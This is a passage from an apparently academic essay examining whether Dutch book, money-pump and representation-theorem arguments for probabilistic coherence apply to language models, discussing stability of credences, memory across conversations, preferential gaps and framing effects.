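She might also adjust her credences before quoting prices. Zollman and Dorst (2024), in *Reflection, Introspection, and Book*, consider someone who has a credence of 0.75 in heads and 0.75 in tails but divides each by their sum, and so quotes 0.5 for both. If she does this only when a bookmaker is around, they regard it as a dodge. If she does it whenever she acts, the adjusted numbers are her real credences. The software around a language model could do the same division. If every later decision used the adjusted numbers, the whole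 system would have coherent prices for that pair of claims even though the model's raw answers did not sum to 1.

### From one bet to several

Even if 40 cents is a fair price for each bet, it doesn't follow that 80 cents is a fair price for the two. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) therefore splits the opening premise into one claim about the price of a single bet and another about the price of a whole book. Getting from the first to the second requires the package principle, which is that the value of a set of bets to an agent is the sum of the values she puts on them separately. The woman with the parcel might reject this principle, because she would sell either bet for 40 cents but can see that selling both means taking 80 cents now and paying $1 tomorrow.

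In ordinary situations, taking one bet can change how much another is worth to the bettor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man with $4 who needs $2 for the bus. He would risk $2 on either of two wagers for a chance to buy a newspaper, but he won't take both, because if he lost both he would have to walk home. Stating the prizes in utility instead of dollars helps with such cases, but the argument then needs an account of utility that doesn't already assume the probability axioms.

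Hájek's other example is harder to remove because the bet changes a belief. He is confident that Labour will win the election and that his wife is in a good mood. But she hates his betting on politics, so once he has bet on Labour he is less confident about her mood. Neither bet shows this effect by itself. Hájek points out that if we exclude such cases and consider only books in which the bets don't interfere, the theorem is false. An agent might break the axioms only among propositions where bets do interfere, and then no permitted book would guarantee her a loss. Defenders of the argument could settle for a weaker conclusion about the remaining propositions, but they think that every violation is irrational.

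An agent may also have no single price for a bet. The person in the earlier example would buy a bet on an obscure election for up to 40 cents but would not sell it for less than 70. For a bet on the opposite result, her corresponding limits are 30 and 60 cents. A bookmaker who sells her both bets collects at most 70 cents and owes her $1. One who buys both from her pays at least $1.30 and gets $1. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) restates the statistician Peter Walley's general result that such ranges avoid sure loss exactly when at least one coherent set of credences fits inside all of them.

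An agent with indeterminate credences is therefore not automatically exploitable. But she can be exploited if she has to give a single number for each bet and picks any number in her range. She might say 0.65 for one result and 0.55 for the other, and so pay $1.20 for two bets that together return $1. Each number is within its range, but the two are incoherent together because they add up to more than 1. A language model that samples its answers can give the same pair of numbers if 0.65 and 0.55 are both likely draws. Zollman and Dorst consider a model of human judgement in which people act on samples of their beliefs, and they find it difficult to say what a Dutch book against such agents would be.

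### From a possible loss to a fault in belief

An incoherent agent may never meet a bookmaker, and if she does, she can decline to bet. Hájek observes that going to Venice exposes a person to the possibility of a painful death there, but that is little reason to stay away. A practical penalty also might not reveal a fault in anyone's beliefs. If the police tortured everyone who broke the probability axioms, breaking them would be imprudent, but the torture would not show that the beliefs were bad.

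Hájek has also objected that the argument as usually stated supports the opposite conclusion just as well. At 40 cents a bet, the woman with the parcel is as willing to buy as to sell. If she buys both bets, she pays 80 cents and collects $1, a sure gain of 20 cents. Whenever prices break the axioms, reversing the trades in a Dutch book gives a set of bets certain to make money, which he calls a Czech book. Coherent prices allow no such set, so the possibility of a sure gain seems to be as good a reason to be incoherent as the possibility of a sure loss is to be coherent.

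His repair, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, is to suppose that agents accept favourable bets as well as fair ones. A coherent agent with credences of 0.5 in A and 0.5 in not-A would buy each bet for 40 cents, and she too would make a sure 20 cents. Everyone can then make a sure gain, but a coherent agent can't suffer a sure loss, because she expects each bet she accepts to at least break even, and a set of such bets cannot lose in every outcome. This restores the asymmetry, but it doesn't explain why a loss that may never happen counts against a belief.

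Many philosophers treat the loss as only a symptom of a flaw in the agent's beliefs. David Christensen, in *Dutch Book Arguments De-Pragmatized* (1996), gives a version of the argument that does not depend on anyone's betting. He proposes that a credence of 2/3 "sanctions as fair" a bet at odds of 2 to 1, meaning that, other things being equal, someone with that credence should judge the odds to be fair, whether or not she wants to bet. If anyone can work out how to make a sure profit from a set of odds without knowing how the world is, something is wrong with those odds, and therefore with any single set of beliefs that sanctions them all.

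Christensen separates beliefs from preferences because he thinks an agent could have beliefs and no preferences at all. If such an agent thought P more likely than "P or Q", its beliefs would surely be defective, and it would be odd to explain the defect by the bets it would make if it had preferences. His version therefore suits a language model, which may not care about money, better than the story of the ruined gambler does. It still faces the package objection, since beliefs might sanction two bets separately but not together. He later restricted the argument to "simple agents" who value only money and value it linearly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a simple agent's loss comes from her beliefs combined with her preferences, so it doesn't show that the beliefs alone are defective.

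The diagnosis also depends on what the bookmaker knows. In *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, Mahtani describes a woman who has a credence of 0.75 that London is a capital city but is only 80% sure that this is her credence. A bookmaker who can see her credences can buy a $1 bet from her for 80 cents that her credence is 0.75, and be certain to win. She seems merely to lack perfect knowledge of herself. Mahtani therefore counts an agent as incoherent only if the bets would lose under every interpretation of their non-logical words. Dutch book arguments about language models need a similar limit. Someone with a copy of the weights could often predict a model's next answer and win bets about it, but winning them would not show that the model's credences broke the probability axioms.

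Ramsey explained the defect by saying that an incoherent person's choice would depend on "the precise form in which the options were offered him". Brad Armendt, who develops this idea, calls it divided-mind inconsistency: the agent evaluates the same thing in two different ways at once. Hájek wonders whether this is inconsistency or just inconstancy, as when diners complain about an inconsistent chef. The difference matters for a model whose price for not-A changes after a question about A. If the model never had both prices at once, it may not have been inconsistent in Armendt's sense.

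### Schwarz's stability condition

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Spelling out a Dutch Book argument*, tries to close these gaps. For any agent X with incoherent credences, he imagines a counterpart, Y, with the same credences but unusual desires. Whenever someone offers Y a bet, she cares only about the money she will make on that bet, so she evaluates each bet separately, and she chooses by expected utility. If her choices together guarantee a loss she could have avoided, there must be a fault in her desires, her way of choosing or her beliefs. Schwarz argues that the fault is not in her desires or her way of choosing, so it must be in her beliefs, which X shares.

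Even Y's beliefs may change because of a bet. Her credence that she will buy no bets today may be high, yet she would be foolish to pay much for a bet on that proposition, because buying the bet would make it false. Schwarz therefore adds the condition that her credences be stable. A credence function is stable with respect to a list of propositions A, B, ..., N if and only if Y regards her credence in A as the fair price of a unit bet on A, her credence in B as the fair price of a unit bet on B given that she has bought or sold the bet on A, and so on down the list. In other words, her credence in each proposition must not change because she has bought or sold a bet on that proposition or on an earlier one.

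The condition is quite narrow, since it allows credences to change in response to news and a later bet to alter an earlier credence. If the bookmaker in the parcel example starts with the bet on A, stability requires the credence in not-A to stay at 0.4 after that sale.

Few people's credences are stable with respect to everything, so Schwarz needs to extend his argument from stable propositions to all propositions. His premise is that if any restriction of an agent's credence function to stable propositions should satisfy the axioms, then so should her entire credence function, because the axioms are supposed to be general requirements of consistency for beliefs about any subject. Richard Jeffrey argued similarly that although nobody can collect on a bet about a distant planet if the truth won't come out in their lifetime, bets on ball games have sensible prices, and the laws of probability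 ought to be the same for both.

Schwarz calls his condition a brute-force response and would like a better one. If A and B exclude each other and the credence in "A or B" isn't the sum of the credences in each, many related propositions will violate the probability axioms too. Confining all the violations to unstable propositions would therefore take some fine-tuning, which gives him some comfort.

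That is reassuring only if the agent has enough stable propositions. An agent's credence in each proposition might survive a bet on that proposition but shift after a bet on any other. Every list of one proposition is then stable, which is enough for the single-bet arguments against negative credences and doubts about logical truths. But the argument for additivity needs several bets, and no list of two or more propositions is stable. If even the lists of one proposition are unstable, Schwarz's argument has no Dutch book to start from. Read literally, his premise would still require such an agent to be coherent, but only because there would be no stable proposition to test. The premise would then amount to the conclusion, without support from any bet.

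Schwarz could reply that stable agents ought to be coherent because of what belief is, and that unstable agents have beliefs too. This reply is fair if an agent has a definite credence in each proposition at a given moment, and the accuracy argument that Hofweber and colleagues use then supports it without any bets. But we were supposed to infer the credences from prices. When every bet changes the next price, we need another way to specify the credences before we can ask whether they are coherent.

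### One conversation or two

Now suppose the seller is a language model that answers 0.4 when a conversation opens with a question about A, and also 0.4 when one opens with a question about not-A. The bookmaker starts a conversation, asks about A and buys that bet for 40 cents. He then asks about not-A in the same conversation, and the model, with the first sale in its context, answers 0.6. If he buys this bet too, he has paid $1 for a certain $1, and selling the two bets instead would also gain him nothing. If he had asked about not-A in a second conversation, he could have bought both bets for 80 cents and made 20 cents.

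| How the bookmaker asks | Price of A | Price of not-A | He pays | He collects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One conversation, A first | $0.40 | $0.60 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Two conversations | $0.40 | $0.40 | $0.80 | $1.00 |

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) reports sure losses when one language model answered related questions in separate sessions, and almost none when a single query covered all 14 events.

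In the single conversation, Schwarz's condition fails because the sale of the first bet changed the credence in not-A from 0.4 to 0.6. The absence of a Dutch book therefore doesn't show that the model was coherent at the start. It may have had credences of 0.4 and 0.4 and corrected one of them. Or its credences may have been 0.4 and 0.6 from the start, and the question about not-A may elicit the 0.6 only when A has come up first. The payoffs are the same in both cases. Separate conversations prevent one sale from affecting the other price, since neither sale appears in the other context, but they leave open whether a single subject holds both prices and bears the loss.

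A bookmaker could avoid some of this by collecting every price before trading. In what Zollman and Dorst call the sportsbook version of the argument, the agent posts a price for each event, and the bookmaker then chooses which bets to buy and sell. A language model that lists its prices in one reply comes close to this, but it still computes each price after the first from text that contains the earlier ones. An experimenter could stop the answers from influencing one another by copying the same opening text into several parallel runs and ending each with a different question.

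Even then, the way a question is asked may affect the answer. Dragonevskiy requires credences to obey a "law of one price" as well as the probability axioms, so that a claim has the same price in every format the model's deployers have declared equivalent. Without that law, a Dutch book can result from the model's sensitivity to wording rather than from a failure to grasp how two claims are related. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), two wordings of the same negation got probabilities that differed by 0.060 on average, about as much as the measured violation of the rule for negations. *Latent Coherence* (2026) therefore separates the variation caused by rewording a question from the incoherence that remains.

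The synchronic argument needs determinacy and elicitation invariance across the set of bets while the bookmaker assembles it, but the credences don't have to persist after that. Once he has bought both bets for 80 cents, the contracts bind the seller even if the model would answer 0.9 about A an hour later.

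## Money pumps and the need to remember earlier choices

A money pump exploits an agent through a series of choices, each of which changes the options that remain, rather than through a set of bets placed all at once. Money-pump arguments therefore depend on how the agent plans ahead and what it knows about its own past, and a language model may have little information about its earlier or later choices.

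### A pump with prices

Gustafsson imagines a coffee drinker who can't taste the difference that one lump of sugar makes. When two cups taste the same to her, she prefers the one with less sugar, so she prefers one lump to two and two lumps to three. But she can taste the difference between one lump and three, and she prefers three because she has a sweet tooth.

Suppose she starts with a one-lump cup and would pay at least 5 cents for each of these improvements. A dealer can then pump her as the dean pumped his professor, by charging her 5 cents each time to swap one lump for three, three for two, and two for one. She ends up with the same coffee she started with and 15 cents less.

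The dealer's success depends on three assumptions about the agent. She must prefer each new cup by enough to pay for it, her preferences must stay the same throughout the swaps, and she must choose myopically, treating each offer as if it were the only one she would get. For the loss to count against her preferences, she must also know the whole series of offers in advance. Otherwise the dealer may know more than she does, and Gustafsson points out that losing to a better-informed opponent need not show irrationality.

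But an agent who knows which swaps are coming can use sophisticated choice, also known as backward induction, which means predicting her later choices and taking them into account now. Suppose the series stops as soon as she refuses a swap. She predicts that if she held the two-lump cup, she would pay to exchange it for one lump. Accepting the second swap would therefore leave her with one lump and 15 cents poorer, when she could stop with three lumps and 5 cents poorer. So she accepts the first swap, refuses the second and ends up with a cup she prefers to her original one.

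A naive chooser also looks at the whole series, but picks an outcome to aim for without asking whether she will stick to her plan. She might aim for two lumps and accept the first two swaps. By then she can no longer keep one lump for free, so she reconsiders and pays for the third swap as well.

Foresight does not protect her against a cleverer dealer. In what Gustafsson calls the Upfront Money Pump, the series ends as soon as she accepts an offer. The dealer first offers to go away and leave her with her one-lump cup for 5 cents. If she refuses, he offers her two lumps for free, and if she refuses that, three lumps for free. Working backwards, she sees that she would accept three lumps at the last offer. The middle offer is therefore a choice between two lumps and three, and she would take two. That makes the first offer a choice between one lump for 5 cents and two lumps for free. She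 prefers one lump even at that price, so she pays for a cup she could have kept for free by refusing every offer. Gustafsson raises the price to over $1,000,000 by adding more offers of this kind.

The agent pays at the first offer, so she has no earlier choices to remember. Gustafsson does not discuss language models, but it seems to follow that this pump could exploit one in a single reply if the prompt described every offer. The model would need to have cyclic preferences and correctly predict how it would answer the later prompts.

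### Sticking to a plan

The coffee drinker could also decide at the start to refuse every offer, and then do so even when she would rather have the three lumps. Philosophers call this resolute choice. Gustafsson distinguishes six accounts of how it might work and rejects them all as answers to the money pump. If she keeps to her plan while preferring to break it, she acts against her own preferences. If adopting the plan changes her preferences, she escapes by giving up her cyclic preferences, so the argument has succeeded. If adopting the plan makes her unable to accept later offers, she has used an option to bind herself that the original problem did not include.

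On two other accounts, the coffee drinker cares for its own sake about keeping to her plans or about avoiding being money-pumped. Gustafsson replies that by the last offer, whatever she could have had earlier is a sunk cost. On the remaining account, an agent should follow a plan unless she prefers to break it. That can't help the coffee drinker, who prefers to break hers, but it could help an agent with no preference either way.

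A resolute language model would face a more basic problem, which Gustafsson has no reason to raise. A plan or a change in preferences made in one conversation can guide another only if the software carries a record of it across. *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (2024) describes an experiment in which a language model chooses between pairs of resources in a game. The experimenters look for cycles in its choices and ask whether it wants to modify its preferences to remove one. If the model says yes, a new conversation run on the same weights but without that answer would presumably start with the cycle intact.

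### Having no preference

The agent so far has had too many preferences to fit together, but an agent can also have too few. Suppose a collector owns a painting, and a dealer offers her a rare book in exchange. She can't say which she would rather have. If she were indifferent, a $20 charge for keeping the painting would make her prefer the book. But even with that charge, she is just as undecided. Gustafsson calls this a preferential gap. It violates the completeness axiom, since she can't compare the two.

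Gustafsson treats a preference as a disposition to rank two options if one were to compare them, much as a calculator can add any two numbers without storing all the sums. On this view, a language model could have complete preferences even if it computed every answer afresh. Gaps in a model's preferences are harder to detect than cycles, because a model that has to pick one of two options will pick one. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) counts replies such as "undecidable" or "incomparable" as violations of completeness, along with choices that depend on the order of the options. A more direct test would be to improve one option slightly and see whether the tie breaks.

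The collector prefers her painting (A) to the painting with $20 less in the bank (A−), but has no preference between the book (B) and either of them. The dealer offers her the book for her painting, and then offers the painting back for the book and $20. Neither trade goes against her preferences, but if she makes both, she has paid $20 for a painting she already owned. She may also refuse either trade. If she settled each choice by tossing a coin, she would lose the $20 a quarter of the time. The dealer can't count on the $20, and he may end up with a painting in place of his book.

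Some writers on AI safety have appealed to "coherence theorems", which supposedly show that an agent must maximize expected utility or else be liable to pursue dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if another available one would leave the agent better off in some respect it cares about and worse off in none. The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that there are no such theorems. He points out that the collector can protect herself by never choosing anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. Having given up the painting for free, she won't pay $20 to get it back, so she keeps the book.

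The policy never forces her to act against her preferences, provided that her preferences are transitive, she knows the possible trades in advance and she can predict her own later choices. To force her, it would have to rule out some option X as worse than the painting she had given up, and leave her with an option Y that she likes even less than X. By transitivity, Y would also be worse than the painting. She would therefore have foreseen that giving up the painting could lead only to something worse, and would have kept it.

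### Yudkowsky's counterexample

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky replied in the comments with what he considered a counterexample. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a penny for each trade around the circle and end up three pennies poorer. If the agent can't compare two goods, Yudkowsky would swap them in whichever direction helped complete a cycle, since he thought an agent with no preference should not object. He combined these money pumps with the complete class theorem, a result about which policies are not dominated by any other, and concluded that at least one coherence theorem exists.

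Thornley answered that the penny trades show only that an agent's preferences must not form a cycle, while expected utility theory requires them to be transitive. An agent that prefers A to B and B to C, but has no preference between A and C, violates transitivity without having a cycle. He added that the complete class theorem assumes complete and transitive preferences, so it can't show that an agent must have them.

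Gustafsson's argument from acyclicity to transitivity requires completeness. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but is indifferent between A and C. She should then prefer C to A−, which is A with a small cost attached. If the cost is small enough, she still prefers A− to B, so her preferences form a cycle. If there is instead a preferential gap between A and C, the small cost may not make her prefer C to A−, and then no cycle appears.

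With free swaps, Yudkowsky's method can exploit an agent that accepts any trade it doesn't mind, but not Thornley's agent, which first checks what it has already turned down. Thornley's policy shows that gaps in an agent's preferences do not by themselves guarantee a loss, though it leaves open whether artificial agents would be driven to complete their preferences anyway.

### What the escape has to remember

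The policy only works if the agent has some record of its past. Imagine two collectors who each own the book and are considering the painting for $20. The first gave up that painting for the book a moment ago, and the second has owned the book all her life. Their preferences and present options are identical. Thornley's policy forbids the trade for the first collector and allows it for the second, so neither can apply the policy without knowing her own history.

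A forgetful collector has other defences. She could decline the first swap because she might end up paying to reverse it and has no prospect of getting anything she prefers. Gustafsson thinks rationality requires this kind of precaution, and he then builds a pump that exploits it, the Precaution Money Pump. In the version below, the series of offers ends when the collector accepts one, and she is undecided between the painting and the book even if one of them costs her up to $40.

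| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | She has the painting, $20 poorer | Offer 2 |
| 2 | She has the painting, $40 poorer | Offer 3 |
| 3 | She has the book, for free | Offer 4 |
| 4 | She has the book, $20 poorer | She keeps the painting, for free |

At offer 4 she might go either way. At offer 3 she takes the free book, because refusing might lead to the same book for $20 and can't lead to anything she prefers. At offer 2 she is undecided between the painting for $40 and the free book. So at offer 1 she pays $20, because refusing might lead to her paying $40. These cautious choices guarantee that she pays for a painting she could have kept.

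A collector who remembers what she has refused can apply Thornley's policy here. After turning down the free book, she won't pay $20 for it at offer 4, so she would keep the painting. After turning down the painting at $20, she won't take it at $40 either. Refusing the first offer can then lead only to the free book or the free painting, so she has no need to pay for protection against the later offers. She therefore avoids the loss that would be certain in this pump if she didn't remember her refusals.

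Gustafsson would object that once she reaches offer 4, the free book is gone and should not affect her choice. He does not think it would be irrational to pay $20 for the book then. He may be right, but Thornley's claim does not require it to be irrational. An agent can follow the policy as a tie-breaker, or a designer can build it in, as long as it never conflicts with the agent's preferences. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) proves a more general result for a similar rule, under which an agent chooses, from the plans it finds acceptable, one that no other such plan dominated earlier. The rule protects naive choosers from dominated plans as long as the chance of an event does not depend on what they plan to do after it, and it protects sophisticated choosers even without that condition. Without the backward-looking part of the rule, sophisticated choosers with incomplete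 preferences can still do worse than they needed to.

Another defence is inertia. The collector could refuse every swap unless she prefers what she would get, which requires her to know only what she holds now. But she will miss some improvements. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) illustrates this with two friends who share a pizza and can each veto a change of topping. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. One vetoes swapping mushroom for anchovy, and the other vetoes swapping anchovy for pepperoni, so they keep the mushroom although the two swaps together would have given them pepperoni.

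In reply, Thornley extended his policy to look forward as well as back, so that an agent should not settle for an option if it could later get one it prefers. Wentworth objected that agents often don't know which trades they will be offered. Thornley answered that an agent can treat an uncertain future offer as a lottery and still avoid any choice it knows to be dominated. Another commenter worried that the policy would complete the agent's preferences over time, since each refusal rules out later choices. Petersen argues that no completion occurs if no new options appear, and that if they do, the number of options the agent can't compare with one another permanently limits completion.

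Finally, a forgetful agent can always make the same choice from the same pair of options. It prefers A to A−, so only its choices between A and B and between A− and B are open, which gives four possible patterns. It can lose money only if it picks B over A and A− over B. Each of the other three patterns matches a complete ranking, so an agent without memory can avoid this pump by choosing as if its preferences were complete.

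### With the transcript, without it, and called afresh

None of these papers analyzes the case of a language model that may or may not see its own earlier trades, so the following is an inference from how such models compute their answers. Suppose the model trades on behalf of the collector and has already exchanged the painting for the book. The dealer now offers the painting for $20.

If the whole transcript is in its context, the model has a record that it had the painting for free, and it can refuse to pay for it. It may still fail to refuse, because following Thornley's policy also requires it to look for the relevant line and give it weight.

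Software often trims a long conversation by dropping the oldest messages. The model may then still have instructions never to accept anything worse than an option it turned down, along with a message that it currently holds the book, but the instructions won't help if the message about the painting is gone. Dropping the oldest messages is a particular problem here because the option to remember is often the one the agent started with. A short list of the best options the agent has given up would be enough, without the full transcript, and the surrounding software could keep the list and block any offer worse than an option on it. The list would have to come from a trustworthy source, since a dealer who could edit it could delete the painting.

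When the software calls the model afresh for each trade, the prompt might include only the facts that it holds the book and can have the painting for $20. That text is the same whether or not the collector used to own the painting, so the model must treat the two histories alike and can't follow Thornley's policy, however capable it is. It could still avoid the loss by always breaking the tie the same way, or by refusing the first swap. But to refuse as a precaution, it would have to know at the first call that a second might follow.

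Losing the transcript also removes the effect that worried Wentworth and Lorell's commenter. A model with no record of its refusals won't narrow its later choices because of them, so the gaps in its preferences remain and the dealer can still exploit them.

### Pumped, or of a different mind?

Suppose the coffee drinker makes one swap a day. On Monday she ranks three lumps first, then one, then two. On Tuesday her ranking is two, three, one, and on Wednesday it is one, two, three. She accepts the same three swaps as before and loses the same 15 cents. Each day's ranking is consistent, and each swap gives her the cup she prefers that day. The money-pump argument does not apply to her because she has changed her mind twice, although a record of her trades would look the same as before.

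It is hard to establish afterwards what a person would have chosen on Monday between the other cups. With a language model, we can restore the text exactly as it stood before the first swap and ask about each pair from there. If the answers form a cycle, the model's dispositions were already cyclic at that point. If they fit one ranking, and its answers from the text before the next swap fit another, its preferences changed during the conversation. It is then reasonable to say that the model changed its mind, at least if something in the text gave it a reason to.

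A model that starts afresh from fixed weights on each call does not change in this way between Monday and Wednesday. If its choices go in a circle, the cause is either differences between the prompts or the random draw. Suppose that on each call the model draws one of the coffee drinker's three rankings with equal probability. Each swap is an improvement under two of the three rankings, so the model accepts all three swaps with probability (2/3)³, or about 30%. If it drew a ranking once and kept it, it would never accept all three, because under each ranking one of the swaps is a change for the worse. Since the rankings are the same in both cases, the extra losses come entirely from drawing again.

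Some evidence suggests that real models behave a little like this. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, repeatedly asked seven open-weight models to choose between pairs of items, such as which of two people a runaway car should hit. One model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. In nearly all combinations of model and task, a single ranking with random noise could not account for the inconsistencies. A mixture of several rankings often predicted new choices better. Chawla and colleagues present the mixture as a description of behaviour and do not claim to have found the rankings inside the model.

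A mixture of rankings can fit better than a single ranking and still fit poorly. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked five models which of two moral violations was worse, and read the probability of each answer from the model's output. In 36 of the 60 sets of comparisons they tested, the more probable answers fitted one ranking, but only 13 sets were consistent with drawing from a mixture of rankings. Since every mixture of the type that Chawla and colleagues use would pass that test, redrawing a ranking can't be the whole explanation, at least for these models and questions. Reversing the order of the two moral violations changed the ranking, or the pattern of transitivity failures, in 26 of 30 cases.

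Wasson and colleagues also found that averaging each model's answers over all its sets gave a consistent ranking for four of the five models. For three of those four, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the individual sets. The average would be of little use to a dealer, because he trades on one answer at a time.

Cycles are not inevitable, though. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investments described by their expected return and risk. The models ranked the investments consistently or very nearly so. Buchanan and Foster warn that if a model's choices did cycle, a trading partner could exploit this to take wealth from the person the model was acting for. That person would lose the same amount whether the model had cyclic preferences or drew a new ranking for each trade.

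## Representation theorems and the need for consistent choices

A representation theorem starts from an agent's preferences and involves no bookmaker or dealer. A researcher could therefore work from a language model's choices without first locating a credence, but those choices must all fit a single ordering. A model that answers differently when the wording changes may not have one.

### What goes in and what comes out

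Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem takes as its input an agent's preferences between lotteries with known chances. If these meet the four conditions introduced earlier (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence), the output is a utility function u. In the statement by Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, the agent ranks lottery L at least as high as lottery M exactly when

Σ L(o)u(o) ≥ Σ M(o)u(o),

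where L(o) is the chance of outcome o in L. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

The proof replaces every lottery with an equivalent one between the best and worst outcomes. In the earlier example of the three holidays, Bangkok was worth a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Suppose a lottery offers a 20% chance of Cardiff, 40% of Bangkok and 40% of Amsterdam. Independence lets us replace Bangkok with its equivalent, so the chance of Cardiff becomes 0.2 + 0.4 × 3/4 = 0.5. The agent must therefore prefer this lottery to one with a 45% chance of Cardiff and a 55% chance of Amsterdam. If Cardiff has utility 1 and Amsterdam has utility 0, the lottery's expected utility is also 0.5.

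Savage's theorem takes no chances as given. Its input is a ranking of acts, where an act is anything that fixes an outcome for each possible state of the world. Leaving your umbrella at home, for example, gets you wet if it rains and keeps your hands free if it doesn't. His seven conditions are roughly these:

1. The agent's ranking of all acts is complete and transitive.
2. If two acts have the same outcome as each other whenever it stays dry, the ranking between them depends only on what they bring when it rains. The same goes for every other event. This is the sure-thing principle.
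3. If the agent prefers outcome x to outcome y, it would also rather have x than y if it rains, or if any other event occurs that it does not treat as impossible.
4. If it would rather stake a prize on rain than on heads, it would do so for any other prize too.
5. There are at least two outcomes between which it is not indifferent.
6. If it prefers one act to another, it can split the possible states into events so small that changing what either act brings in any one of them would not reverse the preference.
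7. If it ranks an act at least as high as every outcome another act could bring, it ranks the act at least as high as that other act. This matters only when an act has infinitely many possible outcomes.

An agent that meets all seven has exactly one probability function and one utility function, up to the choice of zero point and unit, such that ranking options by expected utility reproduces the agent's own ranking.

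The economist Daniel Ellsberg described a well-known violation of the sure-thing principle. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather win a prize on red than on black, but would rather win it on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No probability function fits these choices, because red would have to be both more and less probable than black. Andrews (2026) reports in *Revealed Rationality* that *Sparks of Rationality* found a similar aversion to unknown probabilities in language models. He adds that some people might want a system to have this aversion.

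None of these conditions concerns an agent's inner state, so an agent can meet them without storing probabilities or remembering its last choice, even if it computes each answer afresh. The conditions also don't refer to time. Savage's ranking covers every act at once, including countless acts that nobody will ever offer.

In practice, a researcher learns about the ranking one choice at a time, so she has to assume that a model's answer about A and B in one conversation and its answer about B and C in another express the same ranking. The theorems therefore assume a determinate ordering instead of a determinate credence. That ordering must belong to one agent and stay the same throughout her questioning, however she asks.

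### What the derived probabilities are

If a model's choices do meet Savage's conditions, the resulting probability of rain might describe something in the model or might only summarize its choices. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue that the theorem by itself gives no reason to think the probability describes a state of mind. They point out that one can represent a bank machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic even though it isn't one.

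In another of Meacham and Weisberg's examples, Sherlock Holmes suffers a blow to the head that gives him Moriarty's beliefs and desires but doesn't change his preferences. He is now confident that a certain course of action will endanger Irene Adler, and he wants her in danger, yet he still prefers the course that keeps her safe. The theorem assigns him the same probabilities and utilities as before, though they no longer match his beliefs and desires. Meacham and Weisberg argue that ruling out such a state as impossible requires an extra assumption about psychology, which the theorem doesn't provide.

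The philosopher Lyle Zynda showed in 2000 that even perfectly orderly preferences allow a description with incoherent beliefs. Take the probabilities p from the theorem and define b = 9p + 1, which runs from 1 to 10. Someone with p = 0.6 for rain and 0.4 for no rain has b = 6.4 and b = 4.6. These add up to 11, but b for "rain or no rain" is 10, so b breaks the additivity axiom. Now suppose she ranks acts by

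Σ b(s)u(s) − Σ u(s)

over the states s, instead of by expected utility. This equals 9 Σ p(s)u(s), so the ranking is the same. Her choices fit a coherent person who maximizes expected utility and an incoherent one who follows a different rule. We could dismiss b as p in different units, but then additivity begins to look like a choice of units too, rather than a requirement on belief.

Other objections concern the link between belief and choice. Meacham and Weisberg, drawing on Christensen, note that beliefs are tied to fear, anger, memory and perception as well as to preference. Many people know that cockroaches are harmless but would still rather leave the room than brush one off the desk. Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek imagine a monk who, like Christensen's agent without preferences, has opinions that no choice could reveal. Easwaran also observes in *Decision Theory without Representation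 Theorems* (2014) that these theorems do not guarantee that the constructed probabilities match anyone's degrees of belief. Christensen proposes treating the link as a norm, so that an ideally rational agent would rather stake a prize on whichever event she considers more probable.

These objections are strongest when the agent has beliefs that the derived probabilities could misdescribe. If an agent stores no such beliefs, it is more natural to treat the derived probabilities as a summary of how it is disposed to choose. A model might write that the chance of rain is 80% but accept and refuse bets as if it were 40%. Its derived credence is then 40%, and the written figure is another piece of its behaviour. Real models may do something like this. Andrews cites experiments by Yamin and colleagues in which models' reported probabilities did not fully explain their decisions, although Smolin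 and Wilder found a fairly close fit in the most capable models.

On this view, however, the theorem can't be used to criticize anyone's beliefs. Derived probabilities obey the axioms by construction, so they are never incoherent. If an agent's choices break Savage's conditions, the theorem assigns it no credences, so it has no incoherent ones to criticize. We learn only that no expected-utility maximizer would have made those choices.

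### One choice under two wordings

Suppose a small firm lets a language model choose its shipping. Express (A) costs $20 more than standard (B). When the prompt states that 98% of express parcels and 96% of standard parcels arrive on time, the model chooses standard. When the prompt states that 2% of express parcels and 4% of standard parcels arrive late, it chooses express, perhaps because the late rate is half as high. No utility function can fit both choices, because the facts are the same and it would have to rank B above A for the first choice and A above B for the second. If the model would pay a dollar for each switch, a courier could quote the late rates and charge it to switch to express, then quote the on-time rates and charge it again to switch back.

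We could remove the contradiction by counting four options instead of two: express and standard described by punctuality, and express and standard described by lateness. Each answer then concerns a different pair. The choices of Gustafsson's coffee drinker also become consistent if we count one lump when the alternative was three as a different option from one lump when the alternative was two.

In 2018, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah took this idea to its limit by treating an entire history of the world as an outcome. If a history has utility 1 when the agent does at every point what it would in fact do there, and 0 otherwise, then every agent maximizes expected utility, including a robot that just twitches. Shah was arguing against the inference from coherence to the pursuit of goals, but his example also shows a drawback of the repair. If every pattern of choice has a representation,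 having one doesn't distinguish one agent from another, and it doesn't help predict what the model would choose under a third wording. Savage's ranking also becomes harder to supply, since it has to include acts that bring "one lump when the alternative was three" in situations where nobody offered three.

The philosopher John Broome suggested limiting such splitting by counting two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Taking the last slice of cake differs from taking one of several because it may be rude. Restating a delivery record does not make that kind of difference. Under Dragonevskiy's law of one price for language models, the deployers judge which differences count.

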